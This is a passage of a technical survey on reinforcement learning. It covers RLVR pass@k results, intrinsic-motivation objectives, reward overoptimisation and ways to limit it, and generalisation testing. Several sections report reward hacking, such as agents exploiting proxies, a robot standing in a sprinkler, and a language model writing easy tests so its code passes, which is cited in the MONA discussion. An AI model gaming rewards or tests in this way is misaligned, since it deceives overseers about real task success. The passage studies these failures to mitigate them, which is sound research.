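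Later work supports part of this. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training improved behaviour by changing which outputs a model produced, and did not change its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the model's most common answer is right, but can do harm when the model gives the right answer only rarely. It adds that extending the range of problems a model can solve requires additional methods, such as distillation, a curriculum, search or tools.

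The main challenge to Yue's conclusion comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that a fall in the total can conceal real gains. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the model solves a problem with probability $p = 1/8$ per attempt, its pass@256 is already 1 to 14 decimal places. So once a problem has produced a single success in a group of eight, further training on it can hardly raise pass@256. Most ordinary training therefore goes to problems where it barely improves this measure. That training can still concentrate the model on fewer kinds of solution, which lowers its chances on other problems.

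Chen and colleagues looked for hidden gains by tracking the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems that had been solvable could no longer be solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, scoring each failure as −1, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They then built a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that one 7-billion-parameter model solved on two of their four benchmarks.

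| Training | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| Standard (GRPO) | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Weighted towards unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The jump on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, amounts to only three more questions out of 30. On the other two benchmarks, the new method matched the base model or beat it by 0.2 points, so it mostly prevented losses. Some newly solvable problems may also have been within reach all along, because they were classed as unsolved after only 256 attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of going unsolved in that many.

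The curriculum of Cai and colleagues produced a larger effect. Across five models and three benchmarks, it raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Their method includes worked solutions from a stronger model. Yue's team had already found that such solutions let a model solve problems it otherwise could not, but the new result shows that few of them are needed.

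Yue's measurements have held up well. Ordinary training on final answers mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, and the model loses some rare ones. But it doesn't follow that the base model limits what training can achieve, because a model can learn some new solutions while losing more than it gains, and because small changes to the training remove the loss. The experiments, on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, also leave open what happens with far more training, or when a model can act, see the result and try again. Yue's team named both as ways the limit might be overcome.

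The lost solutions may not matter if the model only needs to answer correctly the first time. They do matter if it will make many attempts and a checker will pick the best, or if training will continue on harder problems. The easiest way to limit the loss is to stop training early. In Chen and colleagues' standard run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised first-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

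### Acting without a task reward

The second complaint is that a fully trained agent has no reason to vary what it does, because in standard reinforcement learning some best policy always takes the same action in the same state. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with animals, which keep exploring after they have eaten. Rats, for example, prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food. The paper proposes that variety is the aim of behaviour, and that food and other rewards are means to it. Several theories replace the task reward with an objective of this kind.

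Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices affect what happens next. It is the maximum mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a|s)} \big[ H(S'|s) - H(S'|A,s) \big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how many outcomes are possible and how evenly probability is spread over them. The first term is high when the agent can reach many different states. The second term, which is subtracted, is high when the results of its actions are unpredictable. In the middle of an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions has an empowerment of 2 bits, enough to choose among four outcomes. At the end of a corridor it can only go back or stay put, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In front of a television showing static, its empowerment is zero because it has no influence over what it sees, so maximising empowerment gives it no reason to stay there.

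The free energy principle comes from neuroscience and starts from the fact that living things must stay within narrow limits, such as a range of body temperature. An agent built on this principle expects and prefers certain observations, and acts to avoid surprising ones. According to Kiefer (2025), *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, such an agent rates a plan more highly if it is expected to lead to preferred observations, and also if it is expected to reveal something about the hidden state of the world. The search for information gives the agent a reason to explore, but only while there is something left to learn. This partly answers a familiar objection, that the agent would do best to shut itself in a dark room with enough food and water, where nothing surprising ever happens.

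The maximum occupancy principle makes variety itself the objective. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_0 + \gamma u_1 + \gamma^2 u_2 + \dots\big], \qquad u_t = \alpha H_t^{\text{action}} + \beta H_t^{\text{result}}$$

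Here $u_t$ is the agent's reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the paths it may take from $s$. The action entropy is high when the agent varies its actions, and the result entropy is high when a given action can lead to varied next states. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each entropy, $\gamma$ is the usual discount factor, and no term refers to a task.

Such an agent will sometimes act predictably now so that it can vary its actions later, because the sum it maximises runs over its whole future. Suppose an agent has nine possible actions, with $\alpha$ at 1, $\beta$ at 0 and $\gamma$ at 0.99. Choosing evenly among them adds $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, at each step, for a discounted total of about 220 if it can continue for ever. A dead agent has only one "action" and adds nothing. Now suppose the agent is running out of energy. If it wanders for ten more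 steps and then starves, its total is about 21. If it walks straight to food for five steps, with no variety in its actions, and then lives on, its total is about 209. It therefore heads for the food, although it gets no reward for eating.

Simulations support this. In a world of four rooms with food in each, the occupancy-seeking agent visited every room, while an agent rewarded for food stayed near one source most of the time. In a game of cat and mouse, the occupancy-seeking mouse lured the cat round an obstacle to get at the food, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. Moreno-Bote and colleagues compared two versions of a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The one with the occupancy objective walked, turned, spun and jumped, while the one rewarded for its speed to the right eventually only ran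 to the right.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested two rival theories, empowerment and the free energy principle. An empowered agent in the four rooms went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and one balancing a pole kept it upright. The free-energy agents also varied their behaviour little, and the researchers proved that in certain settings such an agent is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* also reports that agents following either rival theory settle into a small repertoire of behaviours. However, proponents of maximum occupancy ran these comparisons and judged the agents by variety, which is what their own objective maximises. The environments were also fully observable, so they were a poor test of a theory that values discovering hidden facts.

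### Is the activity useful?

The ant that only runs to the right is doing what its designer rewarded. If the job is to carry a parcel to the right, it is the better robot, and the ant that spins and jumps is useless for that job. A fairer comparison is with an ant that earns 1 for every step it stays upright, because that reward leaves it free to move as it likes. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran this test, and the survival-rewarded ant hardly went anywhere. Maximising reward therefore does produce inactivity when the reward doesn't depend on movement. But a designer who wants movement can reward it, and one who also wants variety can add an entropy bonus to the task reward, as many standard algorithms already do.

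The proponents reply that this again requires the designer to specify everything. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot whose reward balances speed, breakages, noise and energy, with special credit for delicate glasses. The weights are arbitrary, and they become wrong when the robot moves to a student canteen that has no delicate glasses. That is a fair criticism of hand-written rewards, but the occupancy objective gives the robot no reason to wash dishes in either place. The agent acts purposefully only when its survival or future freedom depends on it. A designer could let the robot recharge only after washing up, but would then again have to specify what counts as washed.

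The theory may also depend on preferences, although it is meant to need none. Kiefer argues that these agents appear purposeful because of a survival constraint hidden in the set-up. For example, the ant's designers ended each attempt when its torso touched the ground or rose too high. Without the first rule, the ant might have got as much variety from rolling about on its back as from walking.

The strongest case for rewarding varied movement is in exploration and early training, where the designer wants it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues point out that intrinsic rewards come at every step and so can speed up learning when the task's reward is sparse. This use makes variety a means of learning the task, whereas their theory puts variety first.

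### Can an intrinsic reward be gamed?

An agent that seeks control can spend its time flipping a switch with many settings, since each flip has a different and perfectly predictable effect. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy". Two such agents could also reward each other just by exchanging arbitrary messages and predictable replies. Rewarding information instead doesn't solve the problem. Each throw of a fair die removes as much uncertainty as the last, so the agent can earn $\ln 6$, or about 1.8 nats, per throw indefinitely.

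Proponents of maximum occupancy describe their own version of this problem. A gambler at an enormous roulette wheel, with countless possible bets, would play indefinitely. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the reward for random results, but the gambler would still keep playing because the choice of bets is itself a source of variety.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues answer that such paradoxes are limiting cases that may never occur in practice. They also define an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of states and actions, whereas their intrinsic reward depends on the agent's policy, so an action earns less reward as it becomes habitual. This rules out the simplest kind of hacking, in which an agent repeats one high-reward action, but not hacking that uses the die or the roulette wheel, which offer endless variety in one place. Whidden's novelty reward was also lower for familiar screens, but it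 still failed because of the flowers.

Whether any of this counts as hacking depends on what the designer wanted. The gambler has succeeded if the aim is only varied behaviour. But when the designer wants exploration, learning or work, variety is a proxy, and as with any other proxy, an agent can increase it without furthering the aim.

The more substantial reply is that real agents can't camp for long because they run out of energy. Belikov thinks the problem probably can't be solved by changing the agent, and proposes changing its surroundings. Every action would use energy, and a tired agent's movements would become weaker and less predictable, reducing its control over the toy until it went to find food. Belikov has proposed testing this in a world of predators and prey, with toys and noisy televisions.

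Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues have already tried something similar by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it moved at random whatever it chose to do. Agents spent more time there as $\beta$ rose, but less as $\gamma$ rose, because far-sighted agents accounted for how hard it was to reach food from a room where they could not control their movement. This protection depended on the settings. In the pole-balancing task, where half of the track was unreliable, some agents that valued random results spent so much time on that half that they lived significantly shorter lives.

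## Deciding how far to optimise an imperfect reward

Hand-written scores, reward models, graders and novelty bonuses remain proxies even after their designers have improved them as far as they can, so the designer has to decide how hard to push the agent towards a higher score. Early in training, a better score usually means better behaviour. Past some point, the proxy keeps rising while the intended objective levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. A designer can stop training before that point, penalise the policy for changing too much, or make it choose less greedily. Each of these methods also gives up some of the improvement the reward could have produced.

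### Measuring overoptimisation

To find the turning point, researchers have to measure the intended objective throughout training, and collecting enough human judgements to do so would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers used its choices between pairs of replies to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

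They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a program draws $n$ replies from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the resulting policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_0$, which is the policy before any reward training:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

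The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ favours replies $y$ that $\pi_0$ rarely gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

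Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the strength of overoptimisation. Both depend on the reward model and the method. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-$n$ sampling, choosing the best of 16 replies gives a true score of 0.90. The score peaks at 1.00 when $n$ is about 148 and falls to 0.81 when $n$ is 10,000. Choosing from 10,000 replies therefore gives a lower score than choosing from 16, and needs 625 times as many replies. Stopping well short of the peak lowers the true score only slightly in this example, because the first few replies bring most of the gain.

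Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions then held up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks often hacked hand-written rewards more, though Gao's team compared only two sizes of policy.

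A KL budget that suits one method may not suit another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to achieve the same improvement. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning brought no measurable benefit beyond stopping early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

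Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, a reply that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected true score only 2 points above average. A higher proxy score still means a better reply on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that splitting the optimisation into $k$ equal rounds, and retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score.

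The gold model is itself a stand-in for people, so these curves leave out the evaluators' own mistakes.

The reinforcement learning curve also fits direct alignment methods, even though these adjust a policy to human comparisons without training a separate reward model that could be overoptimised. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

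### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Training used $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all replies is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of $K$, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

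$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit holds because a policy close to the reference can't concentrate on the best replies. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data don't help to choose among the rest. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so the gain grows very slowly with $N$.

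If $p$ is 1%, 100,000 comparisons can support a KL budget of 7.6 nats. A million comparisons can support 9.9 nats, which raises the largest possible gain by only 14%. A designer who collects ten times as much data should therefore loosen the budget slightly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But $p$ is hard to measure in practice, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one. The formula also never falls as $K$ grows, so it gives the point at which further optimisation stops helping, but Gao's curves are still the better guide to the damage beyond it.

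### Why no proxy is safe over all policies

A designer might hope to write a proxy good enough to need no brake. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), proved that this is almost never possible under a strict definition of safety. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be a policy's average return under the proxy and under the intended objective. The pair of rewards is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

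$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy return and lower the true return. The theorem covers all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random. Over that set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one gives every policy the same return.

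The proof is geometric. A policy takes each action in each state with a certain discounted frequency, and its return is the sum of those frequencies multiplied by the rewards. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its frequencies, and under a given reward function, return increases fastest in one fixed direction. For two reward functions that rank policies differently, these directions differ. So from any point surrounded by other policies, there is a hack, meaning a step that increases return under one reward function and decreases it under the other.

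The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a definite list of rooms, this proxy is safe, because switching from one list to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic isn't safe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

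The two-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which earns 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 2. Another cleans the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, which averages 1.2 on both measures. The second policy scores higher on the proxy, although its true value is lower.

Restricting the policies therefore helps only if it leaves gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a useful, unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy the true ranking. A designer choosing among five finished agents has such a set. Considering only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones does not help, because both sets still contain a continuous range of behaviour. Training can adjust the action probabilities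 of most neural-network policies by tiny amounts, so the general theorem applies to them.

The definition is very strict. It counts a proxy and a true reward as a hackable pair even if the proxy would misrank policies only when the agent solved climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would score low on the proxy and high on the true reward. A hackable proxy may also never cause trouble, because training may not reach the policies it misranks.

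### When to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true return. They generated thousands of small environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy further. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it can't be used as an estimate for real projects, but it shows that a hackable proxy often does no harm.

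Their explanation uses the same geometry. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training first moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true return rises too. When training reaches a face, it can go no further in that direction, so it continues along the face. The proxy still rises, more slowly, but the new direction may reduce the true return.

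This gives a rule for when to stop training if the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. If training moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's steepest direction, the proxy rises at $\cos\varphi$ times its maximum rate. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is a further $\theta$ away, and the true return falls once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°. The designer should stop when the proxy's rate of improvement drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. This threshold is 50% of the maximum rate if $\theta$ is 30°, and 17% if $\theta$ is 10°.

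The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true return, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall, although nearly all the others would still be rising. It also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, and the guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates the angle. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule where avoiding a fall is essential. If a designer can occasionally measure the true objective on a sample of behaviour, stopping when that measure peaks is likely to lose less of the true return.

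### Penalising changes in behaviour

The usual alternative is to keep training but penalise the policy for departing from the reference. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose proxies. A designer who rewards average traffic speed is imagining ordinary drivers, for whom higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Pan's agents broke this link by parking cars on the slip road, where human drivers almost never park. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ in the situations that the reference policy visits. They define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true return below that of the reference policy.

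From this they derive a guarantee. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's improvements over the reference, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy has changed the agent's occupancy, meaning how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 1. If $\chi^2$ is 1.25, the true return has improved by at least 0.41. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the lower limit is −0.43, so the true return may have fallen. The paper's training method maximises the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

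The usual KL penalty, by contrast, compares the policies' choices of action in each state and ignores where those choices lead. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference by this measure, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action choices fail to give a general guarantee of this kind.

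The chi-squared divergence is also much more sensitive to behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. Suppose a policy spends 10% of its time on something the reference does 0.1% of the time. This adds about 0.5 to the KL divergence and about 10 to the chi-squared. If the reference does it only one time in a million, the increases are about 1.2 and 10,000.

They tested the penalties in five settings. Three come from Pan and colleagues, but the glucose task swaps the two rewards, so the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy rewards cheap treatment. In the fourth, a robot watering tomatoes can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant appear watered. The fifth is a chatbot trained against a small reward model and judged by a larger one. The table gives the median true return, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

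| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

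Optimisation without a penalty was disastrous in every task, and either penalty prevented most of the damage. The choice of penalty mattered most in the glucose task, where the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward and the action penalty achieved none. In the epidemic task, the occupancy penalty achieved only 11%, so preventing the damage meant giving up most of the possible improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent, and the small difference in results comes from using chi-squared instead of KL. The two would differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

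The table flatters every penalty, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose its strength by looking at the true return, which a designer normally can't see. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this criticism and propose a method that doesn't use the true return. They consider every reward function with the assumed correlation $r$ and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Solving for that worst case gives a tighter guarantee:

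$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

In the example with $\chi^2$ at 1.25, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.41 to 0.50.

In tests on the same five tasks, Liu's policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's, as expected from training for the worst case, and remained competitive on the true reward. Some of the worst-case advantage also came from more careful estimation. Both methods estimate occupancy with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and training that network for longer improved Laidlaw's method as well. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, their method also showed which features an agent was most likely to exploit, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on other features. They still had to choose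 $r$, using values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and report that no principled way of choosing it exists.

### When a small KL divergence hides a large error

A KL penalty can also fail when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than exponentially with its size, as it does for financial losses. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the probability shrinks at least exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that with heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy in KL divergence, with no improvement in true quality.

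When the reward error has a heavy tail, a policy can gain a lot of average reward with little KL divergence from the reference policy by very rarely producing replies whose reward is enormously overestimated. Suppose that under the reference policy, the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion replies. A new policy that produces them once in 100 replies gains at least 10 in average reward, and its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 replies, it also gains at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the error exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, gaining 10 in this way would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large the errors were.

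Kwa and colleagues point out that applying the KL penalty to occupancy doesn't help. A chi-squared penalty would work in this example, because the two policies' chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million. Laidlaw's choice of divergence may therefore matter as much as the choice to track states.

Existing reward models seem less dangerous than the theorem allows. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. They also searched for nonsense text with a high reward. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it could have missed worse cases. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the failure the theorem describes, and a pass-or-fail grader does so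 automatically. But a limit can distort the objective. For example, a trading agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if both receive the minimum reward.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error is light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality, and whatever produces an unusually high error also tends to make the reply worse. A KL penalty alone therefore can't explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

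### Choosing less greedily, and rewarding shorter plans

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the reference policy's options by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, rather than always taking the highest-scoring option. This makes no option more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference policy. If the reference policy does something disastrous once in a million attempts and $q$ is 1%, the quantiliser does it at most once in 10,000. This protection works without anyone knowing how the proxy is wrong, but it depends on a safe reference policy. It also has to apply to whole plans, because an agent that chose from the top half at each of 20 steps could make a bad sequence about a million times as likely.

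Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar limit, since it makes no reply more than $n$ times as likely. Average quality can still fall, as Gao's curve shows. A quantiliser may also achieve nothing useful. Kwa and colleagues studied an equivalent rule that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings true quality back to the reference policy's average, because most of the accepted options passed through error in their scores.

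Another way to limit overoptimisation is to give the agent less incentive to plan far ahead. Karwowski and colleagues found that overoptimisation was less severe in agents that discounted future rewards heavily. Heavier discounting also made finishing the better choice in the boat-race example. But if only the next reward counts, the agent has no incentive to head for a distant finish.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a 2025 method from Google DeepMind, scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how promising it looks. Later rewards don't count towards the action's score. In one test, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it for making the tests easy to pass. Under MONA, the tests earned credit only for how good they looked to the overseer, so the later reward for passing them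 no longer encouraged the model to make them easy. The method doesn't prevent a hack that earns its reward in one step, such as a flattering reply. It also misses good plans whose early steps the overseer doesn't recognise as useful.

| Brake | Protection | What it depends on | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping by angle | Prevents any fall in true return | An upper limit on the angle between the rewards | 10–44% of true return on average in small environments |
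| KL penalty on actions | Limits drift, but can fail with long tasks or heavy-tailed error | A good reference policy | Little or no gain on two of Laidlaw's five tasks |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Limits losses relative to the reference policy | The correlation $r$ and a good reference policy | From 14% to 89% of the possible gain on glucose and epidemic control |
| Quantiliser | Caps how much likelier any bad option becomes | A safe reference policy | Gives up the best options, and may gain nothing |
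| MONA | Removes the incentive for hacks that span several steps | An overseer who can judge each step | Gives up plans the overseer can't appreciate |

For a chatbot with a learned reward, a KL budget and regular checks of true quality are a sensible start. For an agent that acts over many steps, there is a stronger reason to track the states it reaches or limit how far ahead its rewards extend. A robot that learns from random behaviour has no good reference policy to stay near, so the remaining options are early stopping and a better reward.

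### What the theorems imply about fixability

Skalse's result rules out a proxy that differs from the true ranking and is still safe under any amount and kind of optimisation. A reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes will therefore misrank some policies relative to the designer's wider values. Whether training reaches those policies depends on the algorithm, the starting point and when training stops. In four-fifths of Karwowski's experiments, the true return never fell. The theorems support a weaker conclusion than that of Wang and colleagues, who argue that a single score can't preserve everything people value and so describe reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks".

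The theorem also doesn't show that designers must abandon maximisation. Laidlaw's method still maximises a penalised objective, which would also misrank some pairs of policies. But its guarantee covers only comparisons with the reference policy. If the assumed correlation is right, any policy with a better penalised score than the reference is truly better than the reference. That is enough for a designer who only wants a safe improvement.

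The guarantees all depend on a fact about the intended objective, such as the angle, the correlation or the shape of the errors. None of these can be calculated from the proxy alone, so someone has to measure the objective directly, at least on a sample. The correlation also describes only situations that the reference policy visits. Designers often use reinforcement learning to get behaviour that no existing policy shows, and the theorems guarantee less the further an agent moves into such behaviour.

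## Testing performance when conditions change

A penalty for departing from a reference policy limits how far training can change an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't address changes in the agent's environment, such as new levels in a game, a wetter floor under a robot, or an opponent's new style of play. After such a change, some agents lose their skill. Others stay skilful but pursue the wrong goal, and detecting that failure requires a different kind of test.

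### Why a high training score proves little

An agent can do well at a game without learning to react to it. Atari games, for years the usual test of reinforcement learning, can play out identically whenever the player presses the same buttons at the same moments. A search program called Brute exploited this by finding a good sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports that Brute once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

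Researchers tried to rule out this kind of memorisation by adding small disturbances, such as starting agents at varying moments or using "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one. To test whether this was enough, Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes containing both rewarding and harmful objects, then tested them on new mazes. Agents in every group reached the maximum reward in training, but their rewards on new mazes differed widely, and those trained on only ten mazes did badly.

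The researchers then flipped the sign of some objects' rewards at random in the training mazes. With half the signs flipped, an object's appearance did not predict its reward, so an agent could score well only by memorising each maze. Agents trained on few mazes still scored close to the maximum. Random starts and sticky actions did not reliably prevent or reveal this overfitting.

Testing an agent on levels it never trained on reveals poor generalisation. If a program generates each level from a numbered seed, the designer can reserve some seeds and test a frozen copy of the agent on them. Zhang's team ran this test throughout training, which also showed when further training made some agents worse. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda game scored close to the maximum on that level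 but often scored less than a random policy on other levels.

### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the gap shrinks as training levels are added. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs from the left of the level to a coin at the far right, avoiding obstacles. They also built a set of random mazes in which the agent sees only the squares around it. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with the better of two networks.

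| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | not tested | not tested |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
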